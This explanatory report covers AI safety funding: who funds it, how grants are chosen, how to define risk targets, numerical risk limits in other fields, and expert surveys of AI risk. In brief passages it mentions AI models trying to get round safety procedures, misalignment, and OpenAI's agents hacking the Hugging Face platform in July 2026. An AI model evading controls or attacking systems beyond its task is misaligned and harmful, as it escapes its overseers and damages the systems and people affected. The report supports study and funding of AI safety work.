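# Prioritising AI safety funding and measuring it against defined risk targets

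## Who pays for AI safety work and how they choose

AI safety work aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it depends on grants from a small group of philanthropic funders, who must decide which projects to support and how to tell whether the money lowered the risk.

Technical AI safety research looks for ways to build AI systems that do what their developers intend, and to contain systems that don't. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, designs safety procedures that should hold even if an AI model tries to get round them. Evaluation means testing models for dangerous abilities, usually before release. Cybench, for example, tests for cybersecurity risks and LAB-Bench for biological ones. Security work protects a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run the model. Policy work ranges from think-tank studies of controls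 on AI chips to advice on legislation. The last large category is training people. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, had taught over 4,500 professionals by October 2025. It groups all these activities under visibility, safeguards and capacity. The boundaries of the field are unclear, since some projects labelled as safety work also make AI systems more useful in general.

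A catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would kill or injure people on a very large scale, such as an epidemic from a pathogen that someone built with an AI system's help. An existential risk is the narrower possibility of an event that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. An epidemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential. Many funders include misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, under both kinds of risk. Coefficient Giving's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research gave the risk of misalignment as a reason for the call.

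A grant's theory of change is the chain of steps by which it is meant to lower a risk. Suppose a foundation gives a university team $500,000 to write a test of whether an AI model can help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The intended steps are that the team writes a good test, AI companies run it before they release a model, and a company whose model fails adds safeguards or holds the model back. Fewer people then get help with a weapon, and a man-made epidemic becomes less likely. Any of these steps can go wrong. For example, a company might ignore the test or release a model that fails it.

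The baseline is the level of risk expected if the foundation doesn't make the grant, not today's level. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the chance of a man-made epidemic over the next five years is 2% without the test and 1.99% with it. The grant's counterfactual impact is a reduction of one hundredth of a percentage point, even if the risk rises throughout the five years because models get better at biology. If another team would have written much the same test a year later, the grant only makes the test available a year earlier, and its impact is smaller still. Funders have to estimate the baseline because they can't observe what would have happened without the grant.

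### The funders in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work by a wide margin. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, but Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025. Coefficient also funds many other causes. Its chief executive, Berger (2026), wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025.

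Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

A different count, which adds up the public grants from Coefficient's Navigating Transformative AI Fund and its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, gives about $400 million for 2025. It groups grants by fund instead of by Coefficient's own categories and misses any that Coefficient does not publish, so neither figure is a correction of the other. Some commitments also cover several years, such as the three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Money may therefore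 reach researchers more slowly than the totals rise.

Figures for the other funders are less certain, and several are best guesses from public statements. For example, the 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy is double the rise in the total on its website over the first half of the year.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | How the money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | Staff seek out and investigate grants; some open calls |
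| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises large donors; also runs its own funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | A programme on "AI resilience" |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Grants on misuse of AI, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Grant rounds with money from Jaan Tallinn |
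| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Mainly academic research |

The 2026 column totals roughly $1.75 billion, and Coefficient accounts for more than half of it. The total may double-count money that one funder passes through another.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, plans to give away $1 billion across all causes in 2026. Counting that whole budget as AI safety funding would overstate the amount several times over. AI resilience is one of the Foundation's three initial priorities, alongside life sciences and support for communities, and it covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. Other Foundation grants are unrelated to catastrophic risk. For example, the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits in local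 services, the arts and journalism.

Governments also pay for AI safety work, mainly through public institutes that test AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger told Smith (2026) that these institutes have had trouble keeping staff. He thinks this leaves philanthropy to build expertise that regulators could later hire.

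AI companies are the remaining funders. They employ their own safety researchers and sometimes announce large sums for outsiders, though these sums are hard to compare with grants. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help organisations that run essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, the commitment consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's own security tools, with training and technical support. This may well make a water utility safer, but the sum depends on the price OpenAI sets for its own product, and a researcher cannot pay salaries with subsidised access.

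### How they choose

Funders differ widely in how closely they examine grants and who decides on them. Coefficient's two funds made 226 public grants in 2025, averaging nearly $1.8 million. Manifund, an open platform where individual "regrantors" can decide alone, made 234 grants that year totalling about $6 million, or about $26,000 each. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety.

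Funders differ more in their procedures than in their criteria. *Our grantmaking process*, one fund's account of its method, starts from what additional money would achieve, because an excellent organisation with a full budget may have little use for more. It also endorses hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for them. The fund compares itself to a venture capital firm, which also spreads its money across many risky projects. However, an investor can tell from the sale price which companies succeeded, and a safety funder has no such figure.

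Funders still make numerical comparisons. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025 that it could typically point outside donors to AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal grants of Good Ventures, the Tuna and Moskovitz foundation. Part of the reason was that some policy groups need money from several sources to be credible, and some suitable grants lay outside what Good Ventures would support. These are sensible reasons to think an outside dollar goes further, but the comparison has no defined unit, because Coefficient Giving made it without stating how much a dollar reduces any particular risk.

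### Where the next money comes from

In 2025 the usual complaint was that AI safety had too little money. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to climate change work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That ratio is already out of date because AI safety funding has grown, and it is expected to grow by much more than it has so far.

Most of the expected funding depends on shares in two companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, and they opened at $111.50 before falling back, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, worth $112 billion at the offer price according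 to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Employees have also pledged shares, which the company matches three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. Anthropic has put a further 5% of its shares into the Public Benefit Fund. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch estimates of about $80 billion for the fund, $23 billion for the employees' pledges and $53 billion for the company's match. These figures exclude the founders' pledge.

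Little of this can be sold yet. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until May 2027, and the founders must wait up to a year. Employees, however, could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. Some of the donated shares will probably go into donor-advised funds, accounts where a contribution counts as a donation for tax purposes immediately and the donor recommends grants later.

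Not all of this money has to go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund may give to nonprofits or pay communities that lose work to automation, but it may not pay for lobbying or political contributions, according to The News' *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*, published before the listing. The fund's first announced commitment was $200 million to study the effect of AI on workers. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that employees' donations, by contrast, would tend towards AI safety research and groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good.

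The widely quoted forecast of $40 billion a year in new giving predates the listing. Berger used it in his interview with Smith, on the condition that both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. He took it from a rough calculation in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026). Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up three holdings at their May 2026 values: $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees. She assumed that the owners would want to give away 10% of this $370 billion each year, or $37 billion. If valuations doubled and owners gave 15%, the figure would be around $100 billion.

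Replacing her two Anthropic entries with the figures from around the listing brings the total to about $410 billion, or $41 billion a year, and to $49 billion a year with the Public Benefit Fund included. The forecast is therefore roughly the same as before the listing. It covers what donors intend to spend on all causes, from malaria to shrimp welfare, and its largest component is still the OpenAI Foundation's stake. Berger said of the donors' plans that he had "basically no idea what the future would bring". If a tenth of $40 billion a year went to AI safety, a share invented here for illustration, the field would receive $4 billion a year, about four times what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

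Money tied to AI shares can also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent relayed Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, whose money already pays for much of the field, are heavily exposed as well. One reply was that a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That is a fair point about timing, but it doesn't address independence. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Redwood, which Coefficient funds, provided such scrutiny when it helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to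 hack the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

AI safety has few grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world do the job. If they gave out $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17–33 million on average. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. Favaloro, a grantmaker there when it was still Open Philanthropy, said the same of its technical safety grants. He added that searches for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

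Coefficient Giving says a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan, so it sees reason not to wait until donors and grantmakers are better prepared. That reasoning favours general support for capable groups, whose work might lower several risks in ways that neither they nor the funder can specify in advance. A funder could instead name one harm, such as an AI-assisted epidemic that kills more than a million people before 2030, estimate its probability, and pay only for work with a credible prospect of lowering that probability by a stated amount.

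## Defining the risk a grant is meant to reduce

A funder who wants to pay only for work that lowers a particular risk has to replace a phrase like "make AI safer" with a risk target. A risk target states a harm, how severe it must be, the period it covers, the starting level of risk, and the level or change the funder wants to reach. It needs a likelihood as well as a harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, includes both when it says, for example, that a British worker's annual risk of a fatal accident at work is less than one in 100,000. "Prevent AI-enabled bioterrorism" names a harm but no likelihood, so a funder could not tell whether its grants had made progress toward that goal.

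### A worked example

Suppose a foundation starts from "make AI safer" and its staff worry most about biological attacks. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

A funder first has to say which harm a grant is meant to reduce. Suppose it chooses an epidemic that someone starts deliberately with help from an AI model. "With help" could include a terrorist who only used a chatbot to correct his spelling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points to the "but-for" test in law, under which a harm counts only if it would not have occurred without the model. This would include an attack by someone who could not have made the virus without the model, but exclude the spelling case.

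The staff set the severity at more than a million deaths. Koessler and colleagues note that a twelve-month period would suit a company's yearly planning, but developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a one-year target would miss much of the danger. The staff therefore choose the five years from January 2027 to December 2031. They count deaths anywhere in the world, because AI companies sell their models worldwide and an epidemic would cross borders.

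The baseline is the risk without the foundation's grants. The staff estimate that the annual probability of such an attack would then rise steadily from 0.1% in 2027 to 0.3% in 2031 as models improve, which adds up to about 1% over the five years. They think a good set of grants could cut each year's risk by a tenth, for a total of 0.9%. The annual risk would still triple, so the grants would miss a target of keeping it at its 2027 level even though they had reduced it. A target of 0.9% over the five years could also mislead. If AI progress stalled and the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, the total would be about 0.5%, and the foundation would beat its target even if its grants had done nothing. The target should therefore be a reduction of 0.1 percentage points from the baseline, or 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

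The change should also be stated in absolute terms, because "a tenth lower" means little without the starting level of risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be a much bigger loss than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

Finally, the staff have to decide whether the target assumes a certain level of AI capability. Their 1% estimate assumes that, by the end of 2027, the public can use a model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If they think this has a 60% chance, and that the risk is negligible otherwise, the overall risk is 0.6% and their planned reduction is 6 basis points instead of 10. If they keep the condition in the target, the foundation can't claim success just because no such model appeared.

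The finished target reads:

*If, by the end of 2027, a publicly available AI model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, the foundation aims to lower the probability that an attack which depended on such help kills more than a million people worldwide between January 2027 and December 2031 by 0.1 percentage points, from the 1% expected without its grants.*

This sentence is clumsy, but a grantmaker can use it to reject projects. Changing any part of it changes which projects qualify.

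| Change to the target | Effect on which projects qualify |
|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths instead of a million | Defences against viruses that spread too poorly between people to kill a million now qualify |
| End date of December 2027 instead of 2031 | Fellowships for new biosecurity researchers drop out; better filters on existing models stay in |
| Deaths in the United States only | Disease monitoring abroad has to show that it would protect Americans |
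| Any deliberate epidemic, with or without AI | Work on state weapons programmes qualifies even if those programmes never use AI |
| No condition on AI capability | Work to keep virology data out of AI training now qualifies |

As the last row shows, a project that stops models from learning how to make viruses gets no credit under the conditional target, because the target assumes that a model already has this ability. A foundation that also wants to fund such projects needs an unconditional target, or a second target for the probability that a model with this ability appears.

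### Catastrophe, pathway or intermediate goal

The example concerns one pathway to catastrophe. The foundation could instead have aimed to reduce the overall probability of catastrophe, or to achieve an intermediate goal such as getting a policy adopted.

A funder could set a target for the overall probability, such as lowering the chance that AI kills more than a billion people by 2100. This is closest to what most of these funders care about. It measures every project in the same unit, and work that only shifts the danger from one pathway to another does not count as progress. But it rules out almost no projects, because a course for students, a study of chip exports and an experiment on a language model can all be connected to the final outcome in some way. The effect of any single grant would also be far too small to observe.

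A pathway is easier to work with because experts can break it into steps. For biological attacks, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A grantmaker can then ask an applicant which of these steps the project would make harder, and for whom. However, attackers may switch to a different weapon, and a danger nobody has thought of gets no money.

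Setting a separate target for each pathway also fixes how a funder divides its effort. US regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total hardly changed, but an operator could now accept more risk from debris in exchange for less from toxic release. A funder with one combined target could move money to whichever pathway's risk is cheapest to reduce, provided it trusts its estimates enough to compare them.

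The advantage of an intermediate goal, such as passing a law, is that people can see whether it has been met. But it remains uncertain whether the law will lower the risk, and it might even raise it. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) gave the example of tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risks or might increase them by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. The funder called this "sign uncertainty".

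Sign uncertainty can greatly reduce the value of a grant. Open Philanthropy compared two hypothetical grants of $1 million. One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing, so its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. The other has the same 40% chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

(0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 0) = 20 units

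Each unit now costs $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm. Hits-based giving can work when many grants achieve nothing, but it works much less well when grants backfire.

For this reason Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals in 2020. It preferred research into which goals would help, along with training and advice. It did support a few goals it had come to believe in, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems. By 2025 it was willing to be more specific. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* listed as valuable work proposals, such as California's SB 53, to require safety and security practices from large AI developers.

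Open Philanthropy cited a case from nuclear policy as an inspiration. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the Soviet arsenal. Its report helped persuade Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to introduce a law that paid for former Soviet states to dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,616 warheads. A foundation whose intermediate goal was to get that law passed would have spent its money very well. But the number of warheads eliminated is also an intermediate result, because nobody knows how many of them thieves or terrorists would otherwise have obtained.

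### Numerical limits in other fields

Nuclear regulators have had to connect goals at different levels since the 1980s. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how the agency began with the general aim that people near a power plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". In 1986 it turned this aim into two numerical targets. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

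An engineer cannot easily design a valve to meet a goal for cancer risk, so the NRC also used goals for the reactor itself. A reactor's core should suffer severe damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years. The NRC's advisory committee arranged the goals in four levels and asked that each level be simpler than the one above, consistent with it, and not so strict as to amount to a new policy.

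The large-release goal failed this last condition. NRC staff found that it was several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and they could not agree on a practical definition of a large release. In 1993 the Commission let them stop trying to define one. They relied instead on the core damage figure and on a second one, that the containment building should fail in no more than one in ten cases of core damage. This is a warning for AI funders, because even a regulator with decades of engineering behind it chose an intermediate goal that did not match the harm it wanted to limit, and found this out only by doing the calculation.

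Aviation regulators permit lower failure rates for failures with worse consequences. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. For a failure that would seriously injure or kill a small number of people, the figure is one in ten million. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion figure comes from dividing an overall objective of less than one accident per ten million hours among an assumed 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident.

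British regulators use two risk limits. According to Koessler and colleagues, the nuclear industry's limits make a member of the public's annual risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Risktec, a safety consultancy, gives the same two figures for hazardous industries generally, with a higher upper limit of one in 1,000 for workers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first chose the workers' figure because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced.

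Between the limits, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means paying for further safety measures unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For chemical plants, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, valued an avoided death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned ten as a possible upper limit for the ratio of cost to benefit. An operator near the intolerable limit might therefore have had to spend up to £16.5 million for each expected death avoided.

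| Field | Harm | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Prompt death of an average person within a mile | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents |
| US nuclear power | Severe core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US aviation | Failure that kills several people | About 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
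| UK hazardous industries | Death of a worker | Intolerable above 1 in 1,000 a year |

These fields can set such limits because their hazards come largely from machines whose parts they can test. Engineers measure how often an aircraft's individual parts fail and calculate how often the wrong combination will fail together, because they can't watch an aircraft for a billion hours to check the rate of catastrophic failure. The nuclear industry gained such a method in 1975, when a government study produced the first quantitative assessment of reactor safety. AI has little of this kind of data, and many of the worst ways it could cause harm involve people who, unlike machine parts, would change their plans in response to a safeguard.

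Regulators also trust the numbers less than the table might suggest. The NRC has said that its safety goals are "goals" and not limits, and in 1990 it judged the uncertainties too large to use them as licensing requirements. The FAA does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable. It exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the probability rules because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. AI funders could copy this last approach where they can't estimate a probability.

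None of these regulators found the right limit by calculation alone. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the British framework beyond nuclear power. But according to a document published by ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, the limits need not be the same everywhere, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

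### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose applying this approach to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A risk threshold would limit how much an AI system may add to the probability of a given harm. For example, a system must not raise the likelihood of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues also discuss compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used in training. These are the easiest to measure but the least directly related to harm, so they recommend them only as a first filter.

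The proposal is to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a regulator would accept an increase of 0.01 percentage points in the annual probability of an attack that kills a million people. Analysts trace how a model's help could lead to such an attack and estimate that a model able to help trained biologists adds 0.002 points, while one able to help untrained people adds 0.03. The company can release the first model without extra safeguards, but the second needs safeguards that remove at least two thirds of the added risk. The ability to help untrained people therefore becomes the capability threshold. The company then tests for that ability instead of estimating the probability of an attack for every release.

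A company that has just finished an expensive model has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable, and setting a threshold in advance makes that harder. Using the same unit for biological and cyber risks also helps to avoid strict rules for one and lax rules for the other. The main objection is that risk estimates are unreliable, so a company could produce a conveniently low one. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this objection. They suggest outside assessors as a partial remedy and recommend that, until the estimates improve, risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them.

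At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define using either model capabilities or estimates of risk. The three companies that had published frameworks by then (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had all chosen capabilities. The frameworks have since changed considerably, but capabilities remain the usual choice. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) stated that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Neither threshold sets a maximum probability of an attack. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to define risk tiers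 by what their models can do, but also allows them to add estimates of risk.

The Anthropic example shows why a funder can't simply adopt a company's threshold as its target. A model can stay below the threshold and still add to the risk, and a grant that reduces this added risk has value. A company uses a threshold to decide when to stop or add safeguards, whereas a funder wants to know how much its money reduces the risk, whether the model is above or below the threshold. Capability thresholds are more useful for writing the condition in a target, such as the worked example's requirement that a model can guide an untrained person.

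Koessler and colleagues point out a problem with companies' baselines that funders should watch for. If each company measures its added risk against a world that already contains its competitors' models, every company can call its own contribution small, and all of them can behave recklessly for the same reason. Anthropic's current policy has moved some way towards relying on competitors' behaviour. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under the version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A funder's baseline should include what competing companies will probably do, because the funder is trying to predict the world without the grant. But that baseline is a poor excuse for a company, because its own choices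 help determine what its competitors do.

### Whose risk counts

A critic could still object that no definition of the risk is neutral. People who worry about terrorists, about AI systems escaping human control, about a small group using AI to seize power, and about discrimination by systems already in use are competing for the same money. A target that counts deaths favours the first two. A coup that used AI to entrench a dictator might kill very few people and still be a catastrophe. Berger and Oehlsen list both bioweapons and authoritarian control as examples of extreme misuse, but a target defined by a million deaths would cover bioweapons and mostly exclude authoritarian control.

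The aims can also conflict. Keeping the most capable models inside a few secure companies might make the models harder to steal, but it would give those companies more power. A grant to promote this could count as a success under a target for reducing misuse but as a harm under one for reducing concentration of power.

Koessler and colleagues answer a similar worry about company thresholds by arguing that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. Funders make them implicitly too. Berger and Oehlsen focus on the highest-stakes risks and are typically sceptical of regulation they don't expect to reduce the worst cases. Applicants who work on smaller harms are at a disadvantage with such a funder whether or not it writes down a number, but they can at least dispute a written one.

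Funders can't avoid choosing, but it doesn't follow that they should choose narrowly. In its early years Open Philanthropy deliberately funded people who disagreed about the nature of the risks, and Berger and Oehlsen regard this as a strength. A strict target would have made some of those grants harder to justify. A funder that is unsure which harms matter most can set separate targets for several of them and publish how much it spends on each. For harms that are hard to quantify, such as the loss of democratic control, a funder can describe in writing what would count as better or worse, as long as it doesn't treat the lack of a number as a reason not to fund work on them.

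## Measuring the risk and detecting a change in it

The foundation in the worked example wants to lower the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic from 1% to 0.9%. It can ask experts to estimate the probability, calculate it from the steps of an attack, run an experiment on one of those steps, test the AI models, or count attacks. All of these methods have produced useful results, but none can detect a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the risk itself.

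### Asking experts

Surveys of AI risk measure people's judgement, and those judgements differ widely. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers for the research group AI Impacts in autumn 2023. They asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of these answers ran from 0% to 70%.

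Other groups give very different numbers. The table includes figures from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests.

| Who answered | Outcome | Estimates |
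|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 5%; middle 90% from 0% to 70% |
| Experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Middle 90% from below one in a million to 37%, leaving out seven who said zero |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25%; mean 34% |
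| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Mean 50.5% before the event |
| "Concerned" experts in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| "Sceptical" group, mainly superforecasters | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

Part of the spread comes from who chooses to answer. People who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most, and only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part.

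The wording of the question also affects the estimates. Grace and colleagues asked another 661 researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control AI. This can't be more likely than the same outcome from any AI-related cause, yet the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. They also cite a study in which college graduates gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events as examples.

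This makes changes over time hard to interpret. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean answer to the broad question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, while the mean for the question about control fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. On a third question, about the long-run effects of human-level AI, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. A funder who had made large grants in 2022 could have claimed a big success, a small success or a small failure, depending on which question they cited.

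Forecasting panels improve on a one-off survey by asking precise questions and returning to the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's spring 2026 round, which defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid.

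These medians don't show how much the experts disagree or how uncertain each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all its questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about several threats to humanity. When the Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the date it did. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal,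 but individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. People who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long-term risks, so a funder can't settle whether 0.12% or 20% is closer to the truth by listening only to the best forecasters.

Experts can also estimate the effect of safeguards directly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumed that governments and organisations made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. This is closer to what a funder needs to know than an estimate of the risk alone, though it covers everybody's efforts together. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives the headline result as a 20% chance that, within five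 years, AI acquires dangerous weapons abilities or does harm on a scale that could kill millions of people. This is hard to compare with the Institute's 1% by 2030, which refers to a far larger catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

Some of the people who give these numbers put little weight on them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, estimates the danger at 10% to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him saying that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if AI were built in the fastest and easiest way. But he said in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events from which to derive the number.

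### How many answers would show a change

Suppose a foundation surveys experts before making its grants and surveys a different sample afterwards, hoping to detect a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the average estimate of the risk. The number of people it needs depends on how widely their answers vary. Assume for illustration that the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average, is 15 percentage points.

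By the usual standards, the foundation wants no more than a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (the survey's "power"). These two requirements correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

people in each survey = 2 × 15² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 350,000

The standard deviation among the AI researchers was 23 points, which raises the number of respondents needed to about 830,000 per survey. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had recently published in six leading venues, roughly 20,000 people. With 1,321 answers in each survey, the smallest change a funder could reliably detect is about 2.5 percentage points, or 25 times the foundation's target.

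Surveying the same people twice makes a change easier to detect, because someone who is optimistic in the first survey is probably still optimistic in the second. If the correlation between a person's two answers were 0.95 (a favourable assumption), the foundation would need about 17,600 people, given the illustrative spread of 15 points. But people answer in round numbers, so someone who said 5% last year is unlikely to say 4.9% this year, even if the foundation's grants were effective.

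Even a survey of a million people would measure only opinions about the risk. The average risk estimate could fall because safety work had succeeded or because several unimpressive product releases had made researchers less worried, and the survey could not distinguish between the two.

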